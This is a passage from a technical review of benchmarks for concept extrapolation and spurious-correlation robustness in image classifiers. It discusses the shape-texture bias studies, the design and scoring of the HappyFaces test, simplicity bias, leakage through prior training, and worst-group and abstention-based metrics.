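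People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions told them to choose the object they saw and that there was no right or wrong answer. Geirhos and colleagues counted a choice as correct if it matched either the shape or the texture, and then calculated the percentage of correct choices that matched the shape. It was 95.9 percent for people, while among the networks it was 42.9 percent for AlexNet, 31.2 for GoogLeNet, 22.1 for ResNet-50 and 17.2 for VGG-16.

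This test can detect which feature an already trained network favors when the two conflict. Unlike HappyFaces, it does not require the network to find both concepts. Its human group also provides a basis for preferring one answer, so the designers did not have to declare shape the intended concept.

The preference for texture depended on the training data. Geirhos and colleagues made a second version of ImageNet by repainting every photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the category. A ResNet-50 trained on this version classified images by shape 81 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for the same type of network trained on the original photographs. The original network had learned to use texture because texture predicts the category in ordinary photographs.

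### Did the pictures produce the texture bias?

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) disputed the finding in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They objected partly to how Geirhos and colleagues built the conflict images. The texture pictures also contained shapes. A "bottle texture", for example, was a picture of many small bottles side by side. Style transfer also spread the texture over the whole image, including the background, while the shape appeared only once. And the icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have nudged them toward shape when they were unsure.

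Direct evidence shows that the spread of texture affected the networks. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) describes an experiment that blanked out the background of the conflict images and then gradually restored it. ResNet-50's preference for texture rose linearly as the textured background returned. The preference also rose when the object was larger. This is expected if the amount of each feature matters, because doubling an object's width doubles the length of its outline but quadruples the area available for texture.

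The complaint about icons is plausible, but Burgert and colleagues did not test it directly. Their own study of people used written category names instead of icons but included no conflict images, so it cannot show how much the icons contributed to the 95.9 percent.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found another reason to doubt the human figure. They asked 88 people to identify shapes and textures in two sets of images, one of them the original conflict images. Agreement between people was 0.73 for the shapes but only 0.29 for the textures, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. If people often could not identify the texture, they had little choice but to answer with the shape. Geirhos and colleagues had themselves noted that many of the images seemed hard for both people and networks.

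The design may have pushed the two groups in opposite directions, because the networks got a large amount of texture while people got texture they could not easily name. These problems make the size of the gap an unreliable measure of how differently people and networks see. They don't show that there is no difference, though, and 95.9 against 22.1 percent is a wide gap for them to explain entirely.

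In a different kind of test, Burgert and colleagues weakened one feature at a time. They chose 50 ordinary photographs from each of 16 categories. To disrupt shape, they cut the photographs into squares and shuffled them. A coarse grid disrupted an object's overall shape, and a fine grid disrupted the shapes of its parts. A smoothing filter reduced texture, and converting the photographs to grayscale removed color. Twenty people and a range of networks classified the altered photographs. The table gives their accuracy as a percentage of their accuracy on the untouched photographs. CLIP is a network that learned from images paired with text.

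| | Coarse shuffle (3 × 3) | Fine shuffle (6 × 6) | Texture smoothed | Color removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The basic ResNet-50 lost almost three quarters of its accuracy when the fine shuffle broke up the parts of objects, but only a fifth when the filter smoothed the texture. Burgert and colleagues concluded that such networks depend mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces that dependence.

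The comparison is fair only if the shuffle and the filter did similar amounts of damage, and they probably did not. Burgert and colleagues found that a fine shuffle preserved 18 percent of the shape information, while the filter preserved 52 percent of the texture. These percentages come from different scales, so they do not show how to equalize the damage.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put both kinds of damage on one scale. They calculated a ratio, *J*, of how far apart the categories lie to how spread out the images are within each category. The damage done by an alteration is then

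1 − *J*(altered images) / *J*(original images).

An alteration that halves the ratio scores 0.5, whether it acts on shape or texture. Jiang and colleagues compared blurring, which removes texture, with warping, which disturbs shape without creating the hard edges that shuffled squares do. At similar levels of damage, blurring reduced accuracy more than warping in all five convolutional networks. This reverses Burgert and colleagues' conclusion and again suggests that the networks depend more on texture.

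This result is probably not final, because the ratio depends on a fixed, hand-designed description of each image, and a different description might match the two alterations differently. Jiang and colleagues report broadly similar trends with three other measures of separation, which is reassuring. But they also replaced the shuffle with the warp, so the new result may partly reflect the choice of alteration as well as the matching.

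Tests that weaken a feature measure how much a network depends on it to classify ordinary objects, whereas conflict images show which feature determines the classification when two disagree. A network could depend on both features and still classify by texture whenever they conflict. Concept extrapolation is mainly about these conflicts. A shuffled photograph of a cat has only one right answer, so it can't show which of two concepts a network would use. For the study of concept extrapolation, the complaints about how much texture the conflict images contained therefore weaken the original finding more than the shuffling experiment does.

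### Newer images, and the choice between natural and composite ones

Kim and colleagues built a replacement, REFINED-BIAS, with 6,000 images in 20 categories. People recognize ten of these, such as hourglasses, mainly by shape and the other ten, such as strawberries, mainly by texture. The images isolate each feature as far as the designers could manage. People agreed much better about what they saw, with scores of 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture. An ordinary ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.77 on the original conflict images but 0.49, almost exactly neutral, on these. Kim and colleagues changed the scoring formula as well as the images, so both may have contributed to the difference.

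The researchers checked the new test on networks whose training should have had a known effect. Three of these networks were trained specifically to favor shape. REFINED-BIAS measured a statistically significant shift toward shape in these three, but the older test did not. The older test did measure a strong shift in networks trained to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to an image, although that training has no obvious connection with shape. This kind of check is useful for any testbed, but here it relied on small groups of networks and on the researchers' expectations about what each kind of training should do.

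REFINED-BIAS measures how well a network recognizes each feature more accurately than the original images do. It is less useful for concept extrapolation because it shows the features separately, which removes the conflict between them. A better test would first establish that people and networks can recognize each feature alone, then combine the two in one picture at comparable strength.

The same precaution applies to HappyFaces. Aligned AI expected a typical network to follow the word because it is more prominent than the expression. With smaller letters or larger faces, the network might follow the expression instead. A program that has to learn both rules cannot pass the test by following only the more prominent feature, but letter size could still determine how hard the other feature is to find.

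With composite images, the designer can choose the mix rate, produce as many conflict cases as the test needs, and change the strength of one feature while keeping the other fixed. However, assembling the images can add unintended features, such as a faint edge around a pasted bird. Composites can also be hard to make outside everyday scenes. Burgert and colleagues point out that style transfer does not carry over to medical or satellite images. When they weakened features in those images, networks trained on satellite images depended heavily on texture, and those trained on medical images often depended on color. Findings from everyday images may therefore not hold for medical or satellite images.

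Natural photographs avoid the artifacts, but they make errors harder to interpret. Blond men in CelebA may differ from other men in age, lighting or hairstyle, so a network that misclassifies them has not necessarily confused hair color with gender. Images of blond men are also rare, and a tester cannot set the mix rate by collecting more.

Composites are a better starting point than natural photographs, because a tester who controls both features can tell what caused a failure. Natural photographs of the same conflict are then a good way to check a success. If a program separates birds from backgrounds in Waterbirds but fails on photographs of mallards standing on grass, it may have learned to use the edges left by cutting out the birds.

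## What a good testbed has to control and reveal

A designer who can put any word on any face must still decide how often the word should match the face, how large to print the letters and what entrants may know in advance. These choices can determine who passes. Researchers have stated some of the requirements for a good test, and others follow from experiments they ran for different reasons.

### How often the concepts agree

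*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) defines a spurious ratio, the share of examples on which a rival rule gives the same answer as the intended one. At a ratio of 1 the two rules always agree, at 0.5 the rival is no more accurate than chance, and at 0 it is always wrong. In HappyFaces the ratio is 1 for the labeled set and 0.5 for the validation set. For the unlabeled set it is one minus the mix rate, so a mix rate of 10 percent gives a ratio of 0.9.

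The labeled data should have a ratio of exactly 1. In the original Waterbirds it is about 0.95, and the labeled exceptions are evidence against the background rule. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) explains that removing such exceptions makes the problem considerably harder, because the misleading rule then makes no training errors either. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) calls the correct generalization "fundamentally underspecified" in this case. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) reports that ordinary training still uses only the simplest feature.

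The unlabeled data need a ratio below 1. *Combining Diverse Feature Priors* (2021) explicitly assumes this, because otherwise the unlabeled data would contain nothing to contradict the spurious correlation. If the unlabeled faces also had matching words, we could learn little about an entrant's method from its failure.

The final test set should contain both matched and conflicting cases. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a study of text classifiers, plants misleading cues in documents and tests only on atypical examples, where the cue suggests the wrong label. This exposes a program that follows the cue, but if there are only two labels, a program can still pass by reversing the cue. A face classifier that read the word and chose the opposite expression would be right in every conflicting case, but it would score only 50 percent on a set that was half matched pictures, like the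 HappyFaces validation set.

### How easy each feature is to learn

Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to rely on the feature that is easiest to learn. A method might find two rules when they are equally easy to learn but miss one when it is much harder than the other. The designer therefore has to know how much the rules differ in difficulty.

*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) measured this by adapting a card-sorting test from clinical psychology. The researchers trained networks on simple images in which an object's color, shape, size and orientation each predicted its label perfectly. Then they showed the networks objects whose features predicted different labels. For example, a small blue triangle might belong to category 1 by size, 2 by shape and 3 by color, so the network's answer shows which feature it used.

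All three types of network the researchers tried strongly favored color. When they scored the answers by color, accuracy was close to 100 percent. For two of the types, accuracy on the other features was about 33 percent, what a network using only color would get with three categories. The third, a small ResNet, also picked up some size, shape and orientation, in that order.

Scimeca and colleagues then estimated how complex each feature was. They trained networks of different sizes to recognize one feature at a time and looked for the smallest that could learn the training labels with less than 1 percent error. Color needed about 1,200 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), size 4,600 and shape 17,600. Orientation needed more than 273,000. The ResNet had favored the features in this same order.

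Their explanation is that simple rules occupy more of the space of possible networks. If someone set a network's parameters at random, the probability *p*(*f*) of getting a particular rule *f* would be at most about

*p*(*f*) ≲ 2^(−*aK*(*f*) + *b*),

where *K*(*f*) is the length of the shortest description of the rule and *a* and *b* are constants. Each additional unit of length divides this limit by 2^*a*. The formula is only an upper limit, and training does not pick parameters at random, so agreement on the order of four features is modest support for the theory. The measurement is useful whether or not the theory is right, since a designer can run it before releasing a test.

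In those images every feature was equally reliable. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) varies reliability and ease separately, calling them predictivity and availability. Each artificial example starts as two hidden numbers, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut. The sign of each number matches the label with a chosen probability. The researchers multiply each number by an amplification factor and blend the two into a list of 100 values. Amplification adds no information about the label, so an ideal classifier would ignore it.

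The core feature was right 90 percent of the time, but with enough amplification, trained networks relied more on a shortcut that was right less often. This bias grew with the number of layers and was small in purely linear networks, which can only take weighted sums of their inputs.

Hermann and colleagues also derived a rule for very wide networks with a single hidden layer. Let *a* be a feature's amplification and μ its average distance from zero, which is larger for more reliable features. The network is more sensitive to the shortcut when

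*a*(shortcut) · μ(shortcut) > *a*(core) · μ(core).

For features that are right 85 and 90 percent of the time, μ is about 1.04 and 1.28, so the network favors the less reliable feature if its amplification is more than about 24 percent greater. The exact threshold is not very reliable, because the derivation uses several approximations and some of the experiments used amplification ratios as high as 64. But the same pattern appeared in images. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colors predicted the label, and a standard network favored the circle when it was larger, even when the square was more reliable.

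They found the same thing in photographs. They resampled Waterbirds so that the bird predicted the label 99 percent of the time, and varied how often the background did. As the background became more reliable, accuracy on images where the two conflicted fell much further than it would for an ideal classifier. Making the background smaller or removing its color raised accuracy again. A designer can therefore change the result of a test without changing either concept or how often the two agree.

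HappyFaces would be more informative if it came in several versions, with the printed word ranging from faint to very prominent. The designer should measure how easy each feature is to learn on its own, as Scimeca and colleagues did, because *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability rises with its correlation with the label. The designer may also be able to give each feature a single score. *Measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* proposes one that predicts which of two correlated features a classifier will usually follow.

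Armstrong has described a test that deliberately made one feature easier to learn than the other. The labeled smiling faces had a red bar under them, and the frowning faces had a blue one. He reported that ACE, Aligned AI's method for concept extrapolation, separated the expression from the color. This test is harder than many because networks strongly favor color. A reader asked how ACE could work without a lot of earlier training or specialist knowledge. If the network already recognizes smiles, the difference in difficulty between the two features is much smaller. To know how hard the bars make the task, a tester would have to measure that difference on the same starting network that ACE uses.

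### How many concepts fit the examples

HappyFaces has two answers because its designers thought of two. Armstrong told AXRP that the number of answers is "a human judgment of what features are important". That judgment can leave out many features that also fit the labels. In double MNIST, his dataset of stacked digits, each stroke of each digit is enough to classify the labeled images.

The unlabeled images make this manageable, because strokes that always change together can count as one feature. A program can treat hundreds of features as two until it sees images in which features it had grouped together change separately. Armstrong said that he and his colleagues learned from practical work on image classification, rather than from the theory, that the unlabeled images determine which features count as separate.

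His observation suggests a test that HappyFaces does not include. The tester could keep the labeled set fixed and give the program two unlabeled sets, one that separates top from bottom and one that separates left from right. A program that extrapolates from the data should return different rules for each, while one with the answer built in would return the same rules both times.

Real photographs would make this harder, because many unimportant features also vary independently in them. For example, some strokes might be faint in one image and thick in another. A person still has to decide which differences are worth a separate concept.

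Designers can also overlook candidate features. Scimeca and colleagues tested networks on face photographs, with age, gender and ethnicity as the features and two categories for each. The networks favored ethnicity, then gender, then age. They classified the matched faces perfectly, but no single feature accounted for their answers on the mismatched ones. The researchers took this as a sign that the networks were using a fourth, unlabeled feature.

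Another possible explanation is that the network takes a majority vote of the three known features, which would also classify every matched face correctly. Across all eight combinations of the features, such a network would agree with each feature 75 percent of the time, so no single feature would account for its answers. A tester could distinguish these explanations by comparing the network's answers for faces that share the same age category, gender and ethnicity. If the network consistently gives those faces the same answer, the three features are enough to explain its behavior, but if it consistently divides them, it is using something else.

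An unplanned feature can come from the proportions of the labels rather than from the images. Landbirds make up about three quarters of the Waterbirds training set, and *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* identifies this majority as a second shortcut, since a network can do fairly well by always guessing "landbird". It also reports that when there are several shortcuts, measuring availability can miss one that the network learns later than another. Using equal numbers of each label would remove the shortcut from the landbird majority, and this would be easy to do in HappyFaces.

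The number of categories limits what one test item can reveal. With three categories, a single triangle can show whether a system classifies by size, shape or color. With two, an item can divide the candidate concepts into at most two groups, so telling eight concepts apart takes at least three items. A designer who wants to test more than two concepts should use either more categories or a series of conflict cases.

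### Solving the test with inside knowledge

Entrants can use knowledge of the dataset to avoid the hard part of the problem. Two ways of doing this, cropping and clustering, came up in the discussion under *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*. Cropping separates the features by hand. Koen Holtman raised clustering, objecting that HappyFaces mainly tests the sorting of unlabeled data.

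His procedure first sorts the unlabeled pictures into four clusters. Cluster A matches the labeled "happy" examples, B matches the labeled "sad" ones, and C and D are unfamiliar. One classifier then labels A and C "happy" and B and D "sad", while the other labels A and D "happy" and B and C "sad".

If the four clusters are the four combinations of word and expression, one classifier follows the word perfectly and the other follows the expression perfectly, although the procedure does not identify which is which.

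The first step is the least reliable. Photographs of faces also differ in age, hair, pose and lighting, and an algorithm asked for four clusters might sort by those instead. At a mix rate of 10 percent, the two clusters of conflict cases should be only a ninth the size of the other two, so an algorithm could easily merge a small cluster with a large one. The first step also ignores information in the labeled set, which is why Holtman did not expect to win. Hair color, for example, varies within both labeled categories, so it doesn't determine the answer. He suggested semi-supervised clustering, which uses such information while it sorts.

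Labeling the clusters also depends on knowing how the designers built the pictures. There are four ways to label the two unfamiliar clusters, C and D, and Holtman's classifiers cover two of them. The other two put C and D in the same category, using either the rule "smiling and marked HAPPY" or the rule "smiling or marked HAPPY". Both fit the labeled data and the clusters, but an entrant who knows that there is one word and one expression can ignore both rules.

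Holtman was therefore right about HappyFaces as a fixed dataset, but his procedure does not scale well. Ten independent two-valued features would produce 1,024 clusters, even though ten classifiers would be enough to describe them. He made a similar point himself, saying that poor clustering results on the benchmark would be a sign that preparing for every possible split takes more than two classifiers.

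Aligned AI replied that the dataset was a toy model of a tool for catching unforeseen splits. That is a good reason to exclude knowledge of the features from the test, but it also means that asking entrants not to cheat is too weak a safeguard. They might use the knowledge unintentionally, for instance by choosing settings that happen to suit captions.

Moving the word around the picture would stop simple cropping, though an entrant could still attach a ready-made text reader. Geirhos and colleagues' images are harder to divide this way, since an object's texture fills its shape. Organizers could solve the problem more generally by running submitted programs on a second dataset with different features, which entrants learn about only afterward. A text reader or a program that always looks for four clusters would then have no special advantage.

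### Prior exposure through training data

Knowledge can also get in through the training data, even if the entrant adds nothing. Armstrong warned about this in 2026, using the familiar problem of telling wolves from huskies when all the wolves are photographed on snow, and a similar one involving tanks.

The tank problem comes from an apocryphal story about a vision system meant to detect tanks hidden in forests. All the tank pictures were taken in one kind of weather and the pictures of empty forests in another, so the system learned to detect the weather. In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman describe a version of the test made for Aligned AI's software. Comparing unlabeled images suggested that one classifier was relying on brightness instead of what they call "tankiness". More unlabeled images made it possible to generate a better hypothesis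 and helped people understand what the earlier one had been.

Armstrong now thinks a model can easily pass such tests without extending a concept beyond its training data. A model that has seen enough wolves, dogs, tanks and forests can recognize them against any background, because its training data already cover what is being tested. He concluded that benchmark design alone is not enough, and that testers must also control what information and methods an algorithm may use.

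Strict control would mean training every entrant from scratch on the same documented images. The tester could then search those images for wolves without snow, or for smiling faces marked SAD, and remove them. This is practical for small image classifiers but much harder for a system trained on a large part of the internet. Outsiders usually can't inspect that system's training data, and captions or descriptions in it might give the answer even if the images do not.

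A tester who cannot control the training data can invent the concepts. Xu and Tenenbaum invented words like "fep" but applied them to familiar objects. A stricter test would pair an invented symbol with an invented body shape, and generate the images after the model's training had ended. The tester should also try the model without the labeled examples. If the model can already separate the two features perfectly, the test cannot show that it learned to do so from the unlabeled data.

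Systems in a testbed should have some prior knowledge, because Armstrong's hopes for concept extrapolation depend partly on a good model of the world. He told AXRP that a system trained on videos of happy people should be able to find "actual humans being happy" as a possible goal, because that fits the data much more naturally than stock prices or the movements of Jupiter's moons. A system that knew nothing about people could not do this. A reasonable rule is to let systems learn about the individual features, such as smiles and printed words, but not train them on labeled examples in which those features conflict.

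A pretrained network may have already learned the intended feature and still not use it. Hermann and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet also relied too much on the background in Waterbirds. A test can therefore still be informative for a pretrained network if the tester reports what the network could do beforehand.

### Degrees of difficulty

A single pass mark does not show how far a method can extrapolate. *Learning Representations that Support Extrapolation* (Webb, Dulberg and colleagues, 2020) measures this directly with visual analogies of the form "A is to B as C is to what?" The objects are green squares that differ in size, brightness and position. If B is slightly larger than A, the right answer is a square that is larger than C by the same amount. The network chooses among seven squares, so guessing would be right about 14 percent of the time.

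The researchers divided each property's 42 levels into six blocks of seven. Region 1 contains small, dim squares in the upper left, and Region 6 contains large, bright ones in the lower right. The researchers trained the networks only on Region 1. The networks' accuracy in each region depended on how they rescaled their internal signals. Webb and colleagues' own method, temporal context normalization, rescales each object's signals relative to the other objects in the same analogy.

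| | Region 1 (training) | Region 2 | Region 3 | Region 4 | Region 5 | Region 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal context normalization | 99.1 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 72.5 | 71.7 | 61.6 |
| Normalization over small batches | 83.4 | 56.1 | 51.7 | 50.5 | 47.0 | 46.3 |
| Normalization within the recurrent layer | 100.0 | 52.1 | 44.5 | 35.7 | 27.4 | 23.3 |
| No normalization | 94.8 | 23.9 | 23.4 | 19.1 | 17.8 | 16.7 |

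The second and third methods show the value of grading. They are about equally accurate in Region 2, given the variation between runs, but by Region 6 one is twice as accurate as the other. A test that stopped just outside the training range, as Webb and colleagues say earlier ones did, would have missed this difference. Accuracy in the training region would have been misleading, because the method that did better there did worse in Region 6.

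The researchers left out clutter, shadows and three-dimensional objects. They argued that including them would make it hard to tell whether a network had failed because of the extrapolation or because the pictures were complicated. For the same reason, a concept test should start with clean images and add complexity separately.

Distance is meaningful in the analogy test because its designers chose the dimensions. Distance between raw images is less useful, since by Yousefzadeh and Mollick's measure every CIFAR-10 test image lies outside the training range. For HappyFaces, a designer could move from photographs to paintings, cartoons and finally a few drawn lines, and ask people at each step whether they still recognize the expression. This would measure how far a program can extend each concept. The analogy test has no rival concepts, so it cannot show whether a program notices that a concept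 has become ambiguous.

The mix rate measures how much evidence a program needs that two features can disagree, which is a different kind of difficulty from distance. A program might need few conflict cases but fail on cartoons, or need many but succeed on cartoons. Testers should therefore vary the mix rate and the distance separately and report the results as a grid.

### Cases with no single right answer

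Some test items should have more than one acceptable answer, or none, because surveys show that people disagree and because, as Armstrong remarks, a concept can have one clear successor or several. A test with only settled cases would reward confident guessing.

Pictures of faces with words on them can supply several kinds of test item. A smiling face with HAPPY in an unfamiliar typeface is new, but the expression and the word give the same answer, so the program should classify it without asking for help. A smiling face marked SAD is happy if the program should go by the expression and sad if it should go by the word. Even after a person explains that the expression is what counts, the program should remain unsure about a faint smirk, because people may disagree about whether it is a smile. If the program goes by the word and the word is TABLE, neither category applies.

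A good program would respond differently to these pictures. If it flagged all of them as uncertain, it would fail on the unfamiliar typeface. If it always gave a confident answer, it would fail on the smirk, even if most people agreed with its choice. To judge this, the tester needs human answers for each item and should collect them before seeing what the program does.

### The checklist applied to HappyFaces

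HappyFaces meets only some of these requirements. The middle column gives the source of each one, and "inferred" means that the requirement follows from the evidence named there.

| Requirement | Basis | HappyFaces |
|---|---|---|
| The concepts always agree in the labeled data and sometimes disagree in the unlabeled data | Stated by Aligned AI | Passes |
| The test set mixes matched and conflict cases | Inferred from the loophole in all-conflict tests | Passes, with half of each |
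| The designer measures and varies how easy each feature is | Inferred from Scimeca and colleagues and Hermann and colleagues | Fails, though Armstrong's colored bars provide one harder version |
| Entrants do not know how many concepts to find | Inferred from double MNIST | Fails |
| Knowledge of the features gives no advantage | Stated by Aligned AI | Partly passes, but relies on entrants' honesty |
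| The tester controls what systems saw in earlier training | Stated by Armstrong in 2026 | Fails for pretrained systems, since smiles and English words are common |
| Difficulty is graded | Mix rate stated by Aligned AI, distance by Webb and colleagues | Passes on mix rate, fails on distance |
| Some items have no single right answer | Inferred from human disagreement | Partly passes, since it accepts both concepts but has no items that are unclear under each |

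Most of the failures concern what entrants and their systems know beforehand, and the designers could fix them without abandoning the dataset. The most useful change would be to add a third feature, such as a colored border, that matches the word and the expression in all the labeled pictures. Organizers could then run each program on several secret unlabeled sets. In some sets the border would vary independently of the word and the expression, and in others it would always match the word. A program should return three rules for the first kind of set and two for the second.

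## Scoring a system that may have learned the wrong concept

The usual score is average accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, but it can be high for a program that learned the wrong concept. The background matches the bird in 95 percent of the Waterbirds training pictures. If a test set has the same proportions, a classifier that looks only at the background will score 95 percent while getting every picture with a mismatched background wrong. A classifier that recognizes the birds but misclassifies one picture in twenty, whatever the background, would get the same score.

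A classifier that follows only the spurious feature has an average accuracy of 1 minus the share of conflict cases in the test set. A designer could lower the background classifier's score from 95 to 50 percent just by adding more ducks in forests to the test set.

Worst-group accuracy avoids this problem. The tester sorts the pictures into groups by label and irrelevant feature, calculates the accuracy in each group and reports the lowest. The background classifier scores 100 percent on two of the four Waterbirds groups and 0 percent on the other two, so its worst-group accuracy is 0 percent. The classifier with scattered errors scores about 95 percent.

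### Which groups to compare

Worst-group accuracy can only be calculated when the groups are known. Researchers have divided the CelebA portraits into groups in several ways. *HSFM* (2026) groups them by hair color and gender, as Sagawa and colleagues did. *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (2026) tests whether a network recognizes smiles in the same portraits, with hair color as the misleading feature.

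Either grouping can miss a wrong rule. *DDB* (2025) points out that hair length and waviness also go with hair color in CelebA. A network that had learned to look for long, wavy hair would fail on blond women with short, straight hair. But these women are a small part of the group of blond women, so the group's average score could still be high.

Splitting the portraits by length and waviness as well would give 16 groups, some very small. If each group had 25 test pictures and the network's true accuracy was 90 percent in every group, the lowest of the 16 results would typically be about 80 percent by chance alone. With many groups, a low percentile is therefore safer to report than the worst result. *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild* (2023) does this across many regions of the data, and reports very low accuracy at the 10th percentile for a classifier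 whose mean accuracy was reasonably high.

A tester can also look for weak groups without naming them first. *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022) describes each picture by the signals it produces in CLIP, the network trained on images paired with text, then fits simple classifiers to predict from these signals which pictures another network gets wrong. One such network learned to tell old faces from young ones in CelebA. Women made up 39.5 percent of the old faces but 55.0 percent of the network's mistakes on them. Men made up 31.6 percent of the young faces but 57.1 percent of the mistakes on those. The fitted classifiers picked up this pattern better than the network's own confidence did. The method can also caption the kinds of picture the network gets wrong, but it needs labeled examples of those failures.

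If the data contain no conflict cases, searching them cannot separate the intended concept from one that always appears with it. *Discover and Cure* (2023) describes a search for concepts whose influence on a network changes from one part of the data to another. It acknowledges that if every cat in the training pictures appears with a bed, nothing distinguishes "cat" from "bed" as the intended concept. The labeled HappyFaces pictures also lack conflict cases, by design.

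### The two HappyFaces scores

HappyFaces asks for two classifiers, so Aligned AI scores the pair. One score is the lowest mix rate at which both classifiers get more than 90 percent of the test pictures right. The other is the average performance for mix rates from 0 to 30 percent. If *A*(*m*) is the performance at mix rate *m*, this is the normalized area under the curve,

(1 / 0.3) × ∫ *A*(*m*) d*m*, taken from *m* = 0 to *m* = 0.3,

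which equals 1 for a perfect method.

The two scores can rank methods differently. In this invented example, each method's two classifiers are equally accurate, and the tester joins the four results with straight lines to calculate the area.

| | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | Lowest tested mix rate above 0.9 | Normalized area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 10% | 0.88 |
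| Method B | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 20% | 0.92 |

Method A needs fewer conflict cases to pass, but Method B is more accurate once it has enough of them. The threshold matters more to someone who expects conflicts to be rare, though A is ahead only because of a 0.02 difference at a mix rate of 10 percent.

Both methods start at 0.75 because a program can reach that level without separating the concepts. The word matches the expression in half the validation pictures and conflicts with it in the other half. If both classifiers read the word, they get 100 percent on the word task and 50 percent on the expression task, for an average of 75 percent.

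The same floor applies to any two identical classifiers that label the matched pictures correctly. On a conflict case, the word and the expression require opposite answers, and both classifiers give the same answer, so exactly one is right. Their average is therefore ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75, whichever feature they use.

*Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* also gives 0.75 as the level to beat, but says that programs can reach it "by mostly random behaviour". This describes a different pair of classifiers, which both get the matched pictures right and guess on the conflict cases. That pair scores 75 percent on both tasks, whereas the two word readers score 100 and 50. Guessing on every picture would give only 50 percent. The tester should therefore report the two accuracies separately, because a program that learned one concept perfectly has the same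 average as one that guesses on the conflict cases for both tasks.

A method that learned nothing from the unlabeled pictures would still get an area of 0.75, so Aligned AI's best published result, 0.903, is about 61 percent of the way from that floor to a perfect score.

The result at a mix rate of 0 is a useful check because the unlabeled pictures then contain no conflict cases. A program that scores well above 0.75 at that rate must have separated the features with help from something other than those pictures, such as earlier training or a designer who knew where the word would be.

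### Matching outputs to concepts

A program can find both rules without indicating which classifier follows which rule. The tester then has to decide which classifier to score on words and which on expressions, and would naturally choose the pairing with the higher accuracy. This slightly inflates the program's score. On the conflict cases, the accuracies of the two possible pairings always add up to 100 percent, so the higher one is never below 50. If both classifiers guess, choosing the better pairing adds less than one point on average when there are 2,000 conflict cases, but about nine points when there are only 10.

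The bias becomes serious when a program returns many classifiers and the tester keeps the best. If 20 classifiers guess independently on 16 labeled conflict cases, there is a 54 percent chance that at least one gets 12 or more right. With two classifiers, the chance is under 8 percent. *Diversify and Disambiguate* normally uses 16 labels to choose between two classifiers, which is reasonable, but 16 labels would be weak evidence for the best of 20. The tester should match the classifiers to concepts on one set of labeled pictures and score them on another. The tester should also count any labels used for matching as human help when reporting the result.

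Rewarding classifiers only for disagreeing, without using labels, can reward two classifiers that use the same feature. *Diversify and Disambiguate* gives the example of a classifier and its exact opposite, which disagree on every unlabeled picture.

EffiSciences' *Robustness to distribution changes and ambiguity* (2023), a public contest, used a simpler score. Entrants received 20,000 labeled portraits of young and old people, each printed with a word that matched the face, and about 70,000 unlabeled portraits in which the word matched half the time. The score was accuracy at judging age on the unlabeled portraits. Entrants could submit several sets of answers to the leaderboard to test different hypotheses.

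With two candidate rules, an entrant needs only one submission to learn which one the organizers meant, since answers based on the word will score about 50 percent. With more submissions, an entrant could change the answers for a few hundred portraits at a time and keep each change that raised the score. This would improve the score without improving the system's grasp of the concept, so organizers should limit the number of submissions and report how many each entrant used.

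Plain accuracy is also hard to interpret in the middle of the range. EffiSciences reports 64 percent for a baseline program. A program that mostly reads the word could get that score by classifying every matched portrait and 28 percent of the conflicting ones correctly. A program that judges age badly could get the same score with 64 percent of each. Reporting accuracy separately for matched and conflicting portraits would distinguish the two.

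### Systems that can decline or ask

If a system is allowed to decline to answer, the tester should plot its accuracy on the pictures it answers against the share of pictures it answers. Judged on accuracy alone, a system could score 100 percent by answering only a few easy pictures.

Suppose a test has 900 matched pictures and 100 conflict cases, and the intended concept is the expression. A system that reads the word and answers everything is right 90 percent of the time. If it declines 100 pictures at random, it is still right on about 90 percent of the rest. If it declines the 100 conflict cases, it is right on all the rest. It answers 900 pictures either way, so the difference in accuracy comes entirely from which pictures it declines.

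If a system can ask a person for help, the evaluation should also count its questions. Asking for the label of each conflict case would take 100 questions, but a system that has already found both rules needs to ask only one. *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* makes this distinction and notes that the answer to that one question gives information about the system's goal as well as about the picture.

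To combine questions and mistakes into one score, the tester has to decide how many points to deduct for each. If a question loses 1 point and a mistake loses 10, the system that answers everything loses 1,000 points, the one that asks about every conflict case loses 100, and the one that asks a single good question loses 1. The tester should set the penalties before seeing the results, since different penalties can favor different systems.

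Armstrong requires a system to recognize when unfamiliarity matters to values, and this ability needs its own measure. Most tests of novelty detectors measure how well they tell unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. This measure should instead test whether the detector flags a smiling face marked SAD but ignores an unfamiliar typeface.

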